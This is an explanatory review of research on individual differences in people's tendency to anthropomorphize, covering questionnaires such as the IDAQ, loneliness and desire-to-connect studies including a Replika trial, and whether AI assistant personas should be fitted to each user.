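# Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism and Whether AI Personas Should Vary by User

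## Anthropomorphism, default personas and the question of fit

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, especially a mind, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize pets, cars, storms and gods, and now AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer in fluent sentences and often in a friendly first person. Some people do this more than others. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes users who respond to chatbots with trust, warmth and growing attachment, and others who respond with suspicion and unease.

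Most users of an assistant nonetheless meet the same character. A system's persona is the character it presents through its tone, warmth, humour, self-description and way of relating to the user. The default persona is the one a user meets without changing any settings. Varying the persona by user makes sense only if the same persona affects people differently, and if either someone can identify who is affected in which way or users can choose well for themselves.

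### A tendency, a judgement and a design

Researchers often use "anthropomorphism" loosely, for a trait of the user, an opinion about a machine or a feature of the machine. Anthropomorphic tendency is a person's relatively stable readiness to attribute human qualities to many kinds of objects. Perceived humanlikeness is how human a person judges a particular system to be after using it. Humanlike design is the set of humanlike features that makers give a system, such as a name, a voice or a warm manner.

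Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley built a questionnaire to measure the tendency to anthropomorphize, and reported in *Who Sees Human?* that scores on it predict how much moral concern and trust people extend to nonhuman agents. Their earlier paper, *On seeing human* (2007), set out the standard theory of why the tendency varies. According to the theory, people anthropomorphize more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to explain and predict what a thing will do, and when they lack social connection. All three conditions can differ between users of the same chatbot.

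Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish how humanlike a robot is designed to be from how humanlike people perceive it to be, which gives four possible outcomes. People may see a humanlike robot as human, as its makers intended, or they may not. They may see a plain robot as plain, or they may still attribute intentions to it, which Phillips and de Visser call emergent anthropomorphism. So if a company redesigns its assistant to be less warm, some users will still attribute a mind to it.

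In practice, it is harder to separate a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise from their judgement of a particular robot. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, asked 270 people from 27 countries about a humanoid robot. People who were more inclined to explain its behaviour in mental terms also attributed more intention and thought to robots. But the researchers measured this inclination with pictures of one robot, iCub, so their measure of "general tendency" partly reflects opinions about iCub.

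### Agency and experience

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which respondents compared pairs of characters, judging, for example, which was more able to feel pain. The 13 characters included an infant, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Ratings of 18 mental capacities fell into two groups: experience, or capacities to feel, such as hunger, fear, pain and joy; and agency, or capacities to plan and act, such as self-control, memory and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents thought characters with more agency were more deserving of punishment, and found it more painful to harm characters with more experience.

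In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 US adults rated 26 entities, and they rated the AI systems low to moderate on agency and very low on experience, the capacity to feel. On average, they put ChatGPT level with a rock in its capacity for pleasure and pain. These averages obscure the minority who matter most here. An earlier national survey cited in the paper found that 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT to be sentient.

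*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately, each at three levels. Warmth increased perceived humanlikeness, while competence had no significant effect. Over three quarters of the increase came between minimal and medium warmth, and the further increase from medium to maximal was not statistically significant. A company could therefore make an assistant less warm without making it less competent. A chatbot can also seem more humanlike without seeming more conscious. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants rated the most humanlike version of a chatbot higher than the least humanlike version for being "humanlike", but not for intelligence, competence or consciousness.

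### Treating computers as people while knowing better

People can behave socially towards a machine without believing that it warrants such treatment. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues tested this idea, known as "Computers Are Social Actors", in a series of experiments in the 1990s. In the best-known experiment, a desktop computer tutored students, tested them and then displayed praise of its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The first group gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), much as people review someone more kindly to their face. Participants denied that computers warranted social treatment. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers".

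Reeves and Nass thought that this held for everyone, automatically. If they were right, differences between users would matter much less. The evidence has since weakened. The original experiment had only ten students in each group. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated it with 132 people and found identical ratings of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suspects that people are polite to a technology only while it is new. Alternatively, participants today may assume that all computers share data, and may have been polite to both.

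*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* still expects people to respond socially to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktops and give stronger social cues. There is some evidence that this response has limits. Across two experiments with 2,658 people, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people apply different norms to a language model and to a human who acts on someone's behalf in an economic game. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, give a more graded account, in which a face or a human-sounding voice is enough on its own to trigger a social response. Language is a weaker cue, and its effect depends on the wording, with warm and informal phrasing evoking a stronger response than formal phrasing. Individual differences also shape the response. On this account,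 the persona of a text assistant matters a good deal, but more to some users than to others.

### How an assistant gets its default persona

Developers start with a base model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The text contains people and characters of every kind, so the base model can continue in the voice of any of them. Developers then train it further, which is called post-training. Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026 that post-training picks out one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises this theory, known as the persona selection model. Some developers train for character deliberately. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to pick the traits it would most like to adopt. Its picks changed after character training.

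The company then adds a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's first message. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a model may show little of a given persona under its default prompt but a lot of it when the prompt includes instructions to adopt it. Post-training and the system prompt together produce the default persona.

User settings are added on top of the default persona. When someone picks a friendlier tone from a menu, or writes "skip the small talk" in a preferences box, the product typically passes this to the model as further instructions. This is personalization, which means changing a system's behaviour for one user, by that user's choice or from data about that user. Some personalization happens without any setting, because assistants with memory adapt as they are used. Fabes and colleagues point out that a user at the 500th interaction is responding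 to a different chatbot from the one at the 10th, and that the user has partly shaped it.

### The test as an equation

The first condition, that the same persona affects different people differently, can be written as a standard statistical model:

Y = b0 + b1·P + b2·A + b3·(P×A)

Y is an outcome for one user, such as trust, meaning willingness to be vulnerable to a system in the expectation that it will perform as hoped. P is the persona's warmth, with 0 for cool and 1 for warm. A is the user's tendency to anthropomorphize, scored, for example, from 0 to 10. The constant b0 is the outcome for a user with A = 0 and a cool persona, and b1 is the change in that user's outcome if the persona is warm instead. The coefficient b2 is the change in the outcome for each extra point of A with a cool persona. Switching the persona from cool to warm changes the outcome by b1 + b3·A, which comes from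 collecting the terms that contain P.

If b3 is zero, switching the persona has the same effect on everyone. A large b2 would then show only that some users trust the assistant much more than others. *Who Sees Human?* reports this kind of link between tendency and trust. The link gives no reason to vary the persona, since the more trusting users might trust a cool assistant more than other users do by the same margin. A case for fitting the persona to the user requires a nonzero b3 and an interaction with a particular shape.

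### Two invented examples

The following two examples use invented numbers. Let Y be the number of decisions out of 100 that a user gets right with an assistant's help, by accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. In the first example, Y = 80 − 2P − A − (P×A). In the second, Y = 74 + 10P − A − 2(P×A).

| Invented example | User's tendency (A) | Cool persona | Warm persona | Effect of warmth |
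|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 78 | 74 | −4 |
| First | 8 | 72 | 62 | −10 |
| Second | 2 | 72 | 78 | +6 |
| Second | 8 | 66 | 60 | −6 |

In the first example b3 is −1, so warmth affects people differently. But it harms all of them, by 2 decisions at the bottom of the scale and 12 at the top. A cooler default is better for everyone on this outcome, and a warmth setting would only let people choose a worse result, though they might have other reasons to want it.

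Only the second example supports fitting the persona to the user. Warmth might help one person and hurt the other because they start from different habits. A user who rarely anthropomorphizes could ignore sound advice from a cool assistant but listen to a warm one, while a strong anthropomorphizer would listen to either and stop checking the warm one's advice. If half of all users resemble the first person and half resemble the second, both personas average 69 correct decisions, and an experiment that compared only the averages would find no effect of warmth. Giving each user the better persona for them raises the average to 72.

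That gain depends on sorting people correctly. If personas are assigned at random, the average drops back to 69. Sorting must also be more accurate when one type of user is more common. If 80% of users have the low tendency, giving everyone the warm persona yields 74.4 and perfect fitting yields 75.6. A sorting method then has to be right more than 80% of the time, for both types, to beat the warm default. Letting users choose doesn't solve this problem, because strong anthropomorphizers may well prefer the warm persona, which suits them less.

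In an early study, *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) looked for a pattern like the second one. They used a minimal set of cues to give computers a personality and tested them on 48 dominant and submissive people, predicting that each would prefer the computer with a similar personality. They report that people responded as they would to similar human personalities. The sample was small, and the prediction was about preference, which may be a poor guide to whether people make better decisions.

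Subgroup results need more care than they usually get. In *CompanionSim* (2026), women found chatbots less likable and trusted them less when the chatbots behaved like companions, while men showed no significant effect. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the groups differ. Researchers have to test the difference itself, which is b3. Even at face value, the pattern is closer to the first invented example, because dropping the companion behaviours would suit women better and the study detected no downside for men.

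### Moderators and mediators

In the equation, anthropomorphic tendency is a moderator, a characteristic that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. A mediator is a step in the causal path between a cause and its outcome. For example, a warm persona may lead a user to see the assistant as more human, which may lead the user to trust it. Perceived humanlikeness is then the mediator. Phillips and de Visser make the same distinction for robots. In their account, a robot's design has its effect through attribution, and the individual's tendency helps determine how strong that effect is.

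Other studies treat "anthropomorphism" as either a mediator or a moderator. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) treats it as a mediator of the chatbot's social effects, using participants' ratings of the chatbot over three weeks. In *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, perceived intelligence is the mediator and "psychological anthropomorphism" is the moderator. A finding that anthropomorphism affects trust could refer to either role, and readers can only tell which by checking what the researchers measured and when.

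A company that wants to fit a persona to a user could in principle learn the user's tendency to anthropomorphize before the first conversation. Perceived humanlikeness, however, forms only after the user has met some persona, and it changes with that persona. Using it as A in the equation would therefore mix the effect of warmth with the trait that is supposed to alter that effect. A user who calls a warm assistant very human after a week may be a strong anthropomorphizer, or may have had a very warm assistant.

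## How the tendency to anthropomorphize is measured

Researchers usually measure the tendency to anthropomorphize with a questionnaire that covers many kinds of things and that people can fill in before using any particular assistant. *Who Sees Human?* (Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley, 2010) introduced a widely used one, the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ).

### Inside the IDAQ

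The IDAQ has 15 scored questions, which cover the same five human qualities for animals, nature and technology. Each question pairs one kind of object with one quality, as in "To what extent does the average fish have free will?", and respondents answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human–robot interaction, lists all 15 in its entry *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)*.

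| Quality | Animals | Nature | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | fish | mountain | car |
| Intentions | cows | wind | technology in general |
| Emotions | cheetah | the environment | television set |
| A mind of its own | insect | tree | computer |
| Consciousness | reptile | ocean | robot |

Researchers add up the answers, so totals run from 0 to 150. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, participants averaged about 47. They averaged 87 on another 15 control questions about ordinary qualities such as usefulness and durability. *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* quotes one control question, "to what extent is the average camera lethargic?" Someone who gives high ratings to everything will score high on both sets, while a strong anthropomorphizer should score unusually high only on the anthropomorphism questions.

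Researchers usually check such a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different questions go together. Its maximum is 1, and values above 0.7 are conventionally considered acceptable. For the IDAQ, alpha was 0.87 in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, 0.80 in the study with the lethargic camera, and 0.72 and 0.76 in the two conditions of *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*. The last paper also reports good test–retest reliability for the IDAQ, meaning that people get similar scores when they answer again later. A moderator needs this stability, because a score that drifted from week to week would be a poor basis for choosing someone's persona.

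*Who Sees Human?* also reports that people with higher scores place more responsibility on a nonhuman agent and are more open to its social influence, which matters for assistants that give advice. Like the link with trust, these links correspond to b2 in the equation above, not b3.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database gave the IDAQ 69% on a checklist of good practice in building scales. Waytz and colleagues reported tests of reliability and validity, but they didn't explain how they chose the number of dimensions and left ten of the 40 original questions out of the published list. They settled on two dimensions, one for animals and one for everything else, including both computers and mountains.

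### The same total for different reasons

Two invented respondents illustrate why that grouping matters. A gardener who keeps hens gives the cheetah 9 for emotions, cows 8 for intentions and the tree 6 for a mind of its own, but gives the robot and the computer 1 each and the other technology questions 0. An office worker gives the nature questions almost no points, but gives the computer 8, the robot 7, technology in general 3, the car 2 and the television 0.

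| Invented respondent | Animals | Nature | Technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 38 | 18 | 2 | 58 |
| Office worker | 21 | 1 | 20 | 42 |

The gardener's total score is well above the average of 47, and the office worker's is below it. A company that used the total to decide who should get a cooler persona would pick the gardener, even though she thinks of her laptop as an appliance. The technology score ranks the office worker higher, which is more plausible. But that score also covers cars and televisions, and only the questions about computers and robots concern anything close to a chatbot.

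Another problem is that people may give high answers to the animal questions without projecting human qualities onto animals. Someone who rates a cheetah's emotions at 9 may have good grounds for thinking that mammals feel fear.

Irrelevant answers also make a real moderator harder to detect. Suppose half the variation in people's total scores came from views on animals and nature that were unrelated to how they respond to chatbots. An experiment that used the total as A would, on average, estimate b3 at about half its true size. A null result with the full IDAQ is therefore weak evidence that everyone responds to a persona the same way.

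Some researchers have narrowed the questionnaire for this reason. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* used a short version with only the technology questions, adapted to robots.

### Other questionnaires for the same tendency

The Anthropomorphism Questionnaire has 20 statements about everyday thoughts and habits, half about adulthood and half about childhood. One is "On occasions I feel that my computer/printer is being deliberately awkward". Respondents rate each statement from 0 to 6, for a total of up to 120. Clutterbuck, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, argue that such concrete statements may suit many respondents better than the IDAQ, which requires them to think about abstractions like consciousness and free will.

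Clutterbuck and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 492 British adults and found an alpha of 0.91. Yet the answers did not group well into the adult and childhood parts that the scoring assumes. On a standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the questionnaire scored only 0.80. The researchers dropped the weakest statements until nine remained, which raised the index to 0.95. The adult and childhood parts of this shorter version correlate at only 0.27, so people who anthropomorphized a lot as children may do so little as adults. The researchers advise scoring the two parts separately.

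Three of the four remaining adult statements concern a computer or printer, which makes this part more relevant to AI than most of the IDAQ. But they describe machines that run slowly or break down, whereas a chatbot is more likely to seem human when it works well.

The Anthropomorphic Tendencies Scale is the longest of these instruments, with 78 items on artifacts, animals, nature and higher powers by Phillips and de Visser's count. The HRI Scale Database rates it 31%. According to the database's entry, *Anthropomorphic Tendencies Scale (ATS)*, the 2004 paper that introduced the scale did not report the final items or any test of reliability or validity.

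The children's form of the IDAQ has 12 questions, none about free will. A child answers yes or no to a question such as "Does a computer think for itself?" and, if the answer is yes, points to one of three bars to show how much. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, as the HRI Scale Database's *IDAQ-CF* entry explains. *Kids See Human Too* (2016) reports that, among adults, scores on this form were comparable to those on the original. In a further study of 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9, the scores predicted how readily the children attributed lifelike qualities to a robot and a puppet. This is closer to the evidence a chatbot maker would need, because it links a general score to judgements of particular objects.

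### What people mean by their answers

The question "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" has changed in meaning since 2010. A respondent then would probably have pictured a desktop machine, while a respondent today may picture a laptop running ChatGPT. If average scores on this question rise, people may have become more inclined to anthropomorphize, or they may only be thinking of a different computer. The word "robot" is similarly ambiguous. Among the AI systems in the survey by Ladak and colleagues, people thought a Roomba vacuum cleaner least deserving of moral concern and a robot called Jennie most deserving of it, so a respondent's answer about "the average robot" depends on which one comes to mind.

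"A mind of its own" is also an English idiom for something that is hard to control, such as a shopping trolley. Phillips and de Visser distinguish anthropomorphism from personification, a figure of speech that nobody takes literally, such as "Inflation is eating up our earnings". A questionnaire score can't separate the two, and people may well agree with statements about awkward printers as a joke. Everyday grammar adds to the problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, though most people who talk this way are probably just using the ordinary verb.

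Translation also makes comparison harder, because an idiom in one language may become a literal claim about minds in another. *(Hu)man-Like Robots* used a five-item version of the IDAQ with English and German speakers. Alpha was similar (0.74 and 0.70), and the German speakers scored slightly but not significantly lower. *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades* used a nine-item version, on which Germans scored significantly higher than Canadians and Danes. The German speakers in the first study averaged 1.9 points per item, while the Germans in the second averaged 4.3. The samples differed, but a gap that large suggests the choice of items can matter more than nationality.

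A similar alpha in two languages shows only that the items correlate with one another in each. A test of measurement invariance is stricter, because it checks whether people with the same underlying tendency give the same answers whatever group they belong to. Clutterbuck and colleagues ran this test for people with many and few autistic traits, and the 20-item questionnaire failed while the nine-item version passed. A company with users in dozens of countries would need to run the same test across languages before comparing users' scores.

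### Rating one chatbot after using it

Scales of perceived humanlikeness often use nearly the same words as the IDAQ. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants rated seven statements about the agent they had talked to, such as "The agent has a mind of its own". The statements cover all five IDAQ qualities, plus desires and beliefs. Unlike the IDAQ, these scales measure how people see a particular agent after interacting with it.

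Many researchers instead use the Godspeed questionnaire, which was designed for robots. Respondents rate a system on scales between pairs of opposites. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used four pairs: fake and natural, machine-like and human-like, unconscious and conscious, and artificial and lifelike. It dropped a fifth pair because that pair assumes the system has a body. Phillips and de Visser object that the Godspeed items mix how human a thing looks with what people attribute to it. A user might rate a chatbot's prose as completely natural but the chatbot itself as completely unconscious, and averaging the two ratings would hide both opinions.

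*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* keeps its ten ratings separate, including those for warmth, empathy, consciousness and having a soul. A single score could have hidden the difference between seeming humanlike and seeming conscious.

Phillips and de Visser recommend using general questionnaires to study moderators, and ratings of a particular system to study the effects of its design. The synchronization experiment used both. The IDAQ showed that two groups of participants started with a similar tendency to anthropomorphize, averaging 41.0 and 41.5, and a separate questionnaire recorded how human the robot seemed to them.

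### Do general scores predict reactions to chatbots?

If the IDAQ measures a general readiness to anthropomorphize, it should predict how people judge a new kind of thing, but the results so far are weak. Among 305 people in the house facades study, scores did not predict how much they anthropomorphized the fronts of houses. Scores did somewhat better with robot pets. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, people with higher IDAQ scores saw the robots as more alive and were more open to having one as a companion, but the scores explained only about 6% of the variation in the first judgement and 4% in the second. The scores also predicted how likeable people found two animal-like robots, Paro and Petit Qoobo, and this link varied significantly between robots. This is the kind of interaction between person and design that b3 represents, though it was found with robots that people stroke.

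*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) found no significant association between IDAQ scores and either reliance on simulated language model assistants or perceptions of them, which included trust and social presence, the sense of being connected with the system. The study recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, who filled in the IDAQ, watched short videos and answered hard questions about easily missed details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could accept an assistant's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. Each participant used one assistant that wrote in standard American English and one that wrote in the participant's own variety.

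This could mean that a general tendency to anthropomorphize matters little with chatbots, but the participants only saw brief suggestions about video clips and had no conversation in which a character could emerge. The IDAQ may also miss the tendency that matters with chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing evidence of a mind in humanlike language, much as people see faces in clouds. A person could be very prone to this and still rate every television, tree and mountain 0 on the IDAQ, because these don't reply to people in language.

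*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* recorded 29 characteristics of each participant on the first day and used them to predict how human the chatbot would seem over three weeks. One statistical model, with 20 predictors, explained 75% of the variation. Another, designed to work better on new people, kept six predictors and explained about 35%. The second figure is the better guide for a company, which would have to make predictions about users it had not studied. It is far higher than the IDAQ achieved with robot pets, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

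Other researchers have written questions about AI itself. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reworded the scale by Waytz and colleagues to refer to chatbots. About 66% of participants stressed that chatbots lack qualities such as emotions, consciousness or autonomy. But the average rating for enjoying casual chat with a chatbot was near the midpoint, so people who score low on such a scale may not be indifferent to a friendly persona.

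In *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, participants rated the AI they used most on five statements, including "I believe this AI thinks and behaves like a human" (alpha = 0.90). The scale in *Enhancing adolescents' exercise motivation management with generative AI anthropomorphism* has 16 items on personality, empathy and mind (alpha = 0.92). Both scales are relevant and internally consistent, but their scores, like any ratings made after use, partly reflect the persona the user encountered.

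A question about chatbots in general would be less affected by this problem. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) asks language models one in the style of the IDAQ: "To what extent do conversational chatbots have minds of their own?" People could also answer it before they use a new assistant. Those who already use chatbots would still answer partly from experience with existing products' default personas.

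## Motives, personality traits and beliefs that predict anthropomorphism

General questionnaires only weakly predict how someone will see a chatbot, so researchers have also studied people's motives, personalities and beliefs. Most of this work starts from the theory Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo set out in *On seeing human*. The theory has three factors, one concerning knowledge and two concerning motives.

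### The three-factor theory

The theory treats anthropomorphism as reasoning from the familiar to the unfamiliar. People know more about humans than about anything else, and their own minds are the most readily available example. When they meet a strange thing that moves or talks, they start from what they know about people. They may then correct this first guess if they know something else about the thing and make the effort to apply it. Epley and colleagues call this factor elicited agent knowledge. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of the theory from Epley's own university, gives eyes and a voice as examples of the human features that trigger it. The theory predicts more anthropomorphism among people who have no other account of how a thing works, and less among people who enjoy thinking hard, because they are more likely to revise a first impression.

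Effectance motivation is the desire to explain, predict and control one's surroundings. Attributing intentions to a thing makes its behaviour easier to follow. Waytz (2013) describes a 1944 experiment in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, in which Heider and Simmel showed 30 people an animation of moving shapes, and all but one described it as a human drama. Heider later argued that the film looks chaotic until viewers attribute motives to the shapes. On this account, people with a strong need for control should anthropomorphize more, and everyone should do so more when a thing behaves unpredictably.

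Sociality motivation is the wish for contact and affiliation. Something with a mind can be company, so people who lack connection with other humans should be quicker to attribute minds to nonhuman things.

Confusing answers and kind ones could therefore both make a chatbot seem more human, for different reasons and to different people. If a company made its assistant less warm, confusing answers could still have this effect.

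### The wish to predict and control

The evidence for effectance motivation is fairly good, though it comes from gadgets, robots and animals. Waytz describes five studies he and his colleagues published in 2010. In the first, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to think their computers had minds. This is only a correlation, and people who see their computer as wilful may also remember more of its failures. In three other studies, people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. They also showed more activity in brain regions involved in thinking about other minds.

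The remaining study varied participants' motivation and kept the robot the same. Everyone watched videos of the robot, but the researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, money for predicting what it would do. Those participants anthropomorphized the robot more.

In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) surveyed 885 Americans and likewise found that people who thought gadgets were easier to control tended to anthropomorphize them less.

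Only some of this work concerns differences between people. Waytz reports a study in which participants watched two dogs, one of which moved less predictably. Participants anthropomorphized the unpredictable dog more, and those with a strong desire for control anthropomorphized both dogs more. The second finding corresponds to b2 in the equation above, because it is a difference between people that holds for both dogs. If these results carry over to chatbots, an erratic assistant will seem more human whatever its tone, and making it more reliable would reduce anthropomorphism for everyone without changing its persona.

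### Loneliness and attachment anxiety

The claim that loneliness increases anthropomorphism has received more attention but held up less well. Epley, Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo reported three studies in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In one, chronically lonely people anthropomorphized technological gadgets more than others did. In the other two, the researchers induced loneliness, for instance by telling people they were the type to end up alone. These participants attributed more human qualities to pets and reported stronger belief in supernatural agents such as God.

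*Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci repeated the gadget study in 2016 with 178 people, many more than the original. Participants read about four gadgets, including an alarm clock that rolls off the nightstand when it rings, and rated them on social and nonsocial qualities. Lonelier people again gave the gadgets more human traits. But attachment anxiety, a preoccupation with closeness combined with sensitivity to rejection, was a stronger predictor than loneliness. Attachment avoidance, another form of insecurity in relationships, did not predict anthropomorphism. Bartz took this to mean that people anthropomorphize out of an intense need to find support.

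In the same experiment, some participants first thought and wrote about a person they were close to, and others about an acquaintance. Those who had thought of someone close then anthropomorphized the gadgets less. If a few minutes of writing can shift the score, part of what looks like a personal tendency varies from day to day.

Xiao and colleagues ran the largest test of the claim that lonelier people anthropomorphize more. It was a Registered Report, so reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. They measured chronic loneliness and the anthropomorphism of gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found weak-to-no support for a positive link. Chris Chambers, the editor who handled the review, called the result a non-replication. He also notes in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism* (2024) that earlier attempts to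 induce loneliness had mixed results.

The replication may have failed because loneliness doesn't matter, or because the study measured anthropomorphism too poorly to tell. In their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*, a published answer to the reviewers, Xiao and colleagues concede that many responses were at the bottom of the scale and that measures meant to capture the same tendency correlated only weakly with one another. They had also kept the gadgets from 2008, which may no longer impress people. They point out that critics can fault replicators either for using dated materials or for changing them.

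Other researchers still build on the original finding. Phillips and de Visser say that empirical studies have supported the link between disconnection and anthropomorphism. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* also starts from this link, but adds that lonely people tend to be distrustful and withdrawn in face-to-face contact. That may be why loneliness predicts anthropomorphism so poorly, since a loneliness scale gives the same score to someone who badly wants company and someone who has given up on it.

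Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, separated some of these motives. They used the nine-item Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, whose adult part measures "present anthropomorphism". Among 217 Chinese adults, loneliness correlated with present anthropomorphism at 0.22. Among another 214, people who feared criticism and rejection scored higher on present anthropomorphism, while the need to belong and the liking for company made no significant difference. This resembles the 2016 result, in which anxiety about relationships mattered more than a lack of them. But the score mostly reflects feelings about awkward computers and printers. People who expect rejection from others may well expect it from machines too, which is very different from seeing a chatbot as a friend.

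### Three weeks with a companion chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested loneliness against a related motive with an actual chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 completed the study, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

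Before they knew their task, participants completed a 20-item loneliness scale and answered three questions about their desire to connect, such as how much they wanted company "right now". On days 7, 14 and 21, they rated Replika or the games on 22 items about experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness. Loneliness on day 1 did not predict how much people anthropomorphized Replika (ρ = 0.03, where ρ is a rank correlation), but the desire to connect did (ρ = 0.40).

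Both correlations are imprecise because the sample had only 78 people. The correlation of 0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.19 to 0.25, so a weak link like the one Gao and colleagues found remains possible. The range for the desire to connect is about 0.19 to 0.57, which excludes zero, but the link could be modest or strong.

Participants attributed some mind even to the word games, perhaps as if they were playing an opponent, but the desire to connect did not predict how much mind they attributed (ρ = 0.07). A standard comparison of 0.40 with 0.07 gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 100. This is an interaction between person and thing, like b3 in the equation. It suggests that people who want company look for minds only where conversation seems possible. However, a chatbot and a crossword differ far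 more than a warm and a cool persona do, and the study measured perceived humanlikeness, not trust or the quality of decisions.

The desire to connect also changes from week to week. The Replika and games groups did not differ on day 1, but by day 7 the desire averaged 1.95 out of 5 in the Replika group and 1.46 in the games group. The gap was similar on day 14, and by day 21 the groups again did not differ. A company that asked users about this desire at sign-up could have an outdated answer within a week.

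### From wanting company to reporting an effect

Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants whether their daily task had helped or harmed their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. They first scored only the size of the reported impact, so that "very harmful" and "very helpful" counted equally. The reported impact was larger among participants who anthropomorphized Replika more (ρ = 0.52).

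The researchers then fitted a mediation model in which the desire to connect leads people to anthropomorphize the chatbot, which in turn leads to a larger impact. The estimate was 0.54 for the first step and 0.30 for the second. Multiplying them gives an indirect effect of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.33. The total effect was 0.29, so anthropomorphism accounted for a little over half of it. The remaining direct effect, 0.13, was not statistically significant.

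This is consistent with anthropomorphism being a mediator but doesn't establish it. The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika or play games, but they didn't randomize how much people anthropomorphized. Participants also rated the chatbot's humanlikeness and its impact in the same surveys, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who found the chats helpful might come to see Replika as more human.

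The results from the games group are another reason for caution. The estimate for the second step was 0.31, practically the same as with Replika, yet Wordle is unlikely to have changed anyone's family relationships by seeming human. Some people probably choose higher numbers on both kinds of question, which may also explain part of the link in the Replika group. Only the first step, from wanting company to anthropomorphizing, was specific to the chatbot.

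People who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported that it had a more positive impact on their relationships. The correlation between anthropomorphism and impact, scored for both direction and size, rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. Yet they scored no differently from other participants on a separate 18-item scale of social health, which covers friendships, belonging and support. This test was not very sensitive, because it compared average scores rather than each person's change over the three weeks.

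The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported social impact. Nor did the researchers find a larger impact among the 31 Replika users they classed as psychologically vulnerable, based on measures such as low self-esteem and mental health conditions. Four weeks after the study, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players. The researchers paid the Replika users to use the app, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

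### Why 35% is a safer figure than 75%

Guingrich and Graziano built two statistical models to predict who would anthropomorphize Replika. The one with 20 predictors explained 75% of the variation, and the other explained 35%. The 75% is probably inflated, because the study had only 78 people, fewer than four for each predictor. With that many people, even 20 random predictors would explain about 26% of the variation on average. The 75% is corrected for the number of predictors, but not for the use of a stepwise procedure that chose those 20 from 29 candidates based on how well they fitted these same people.

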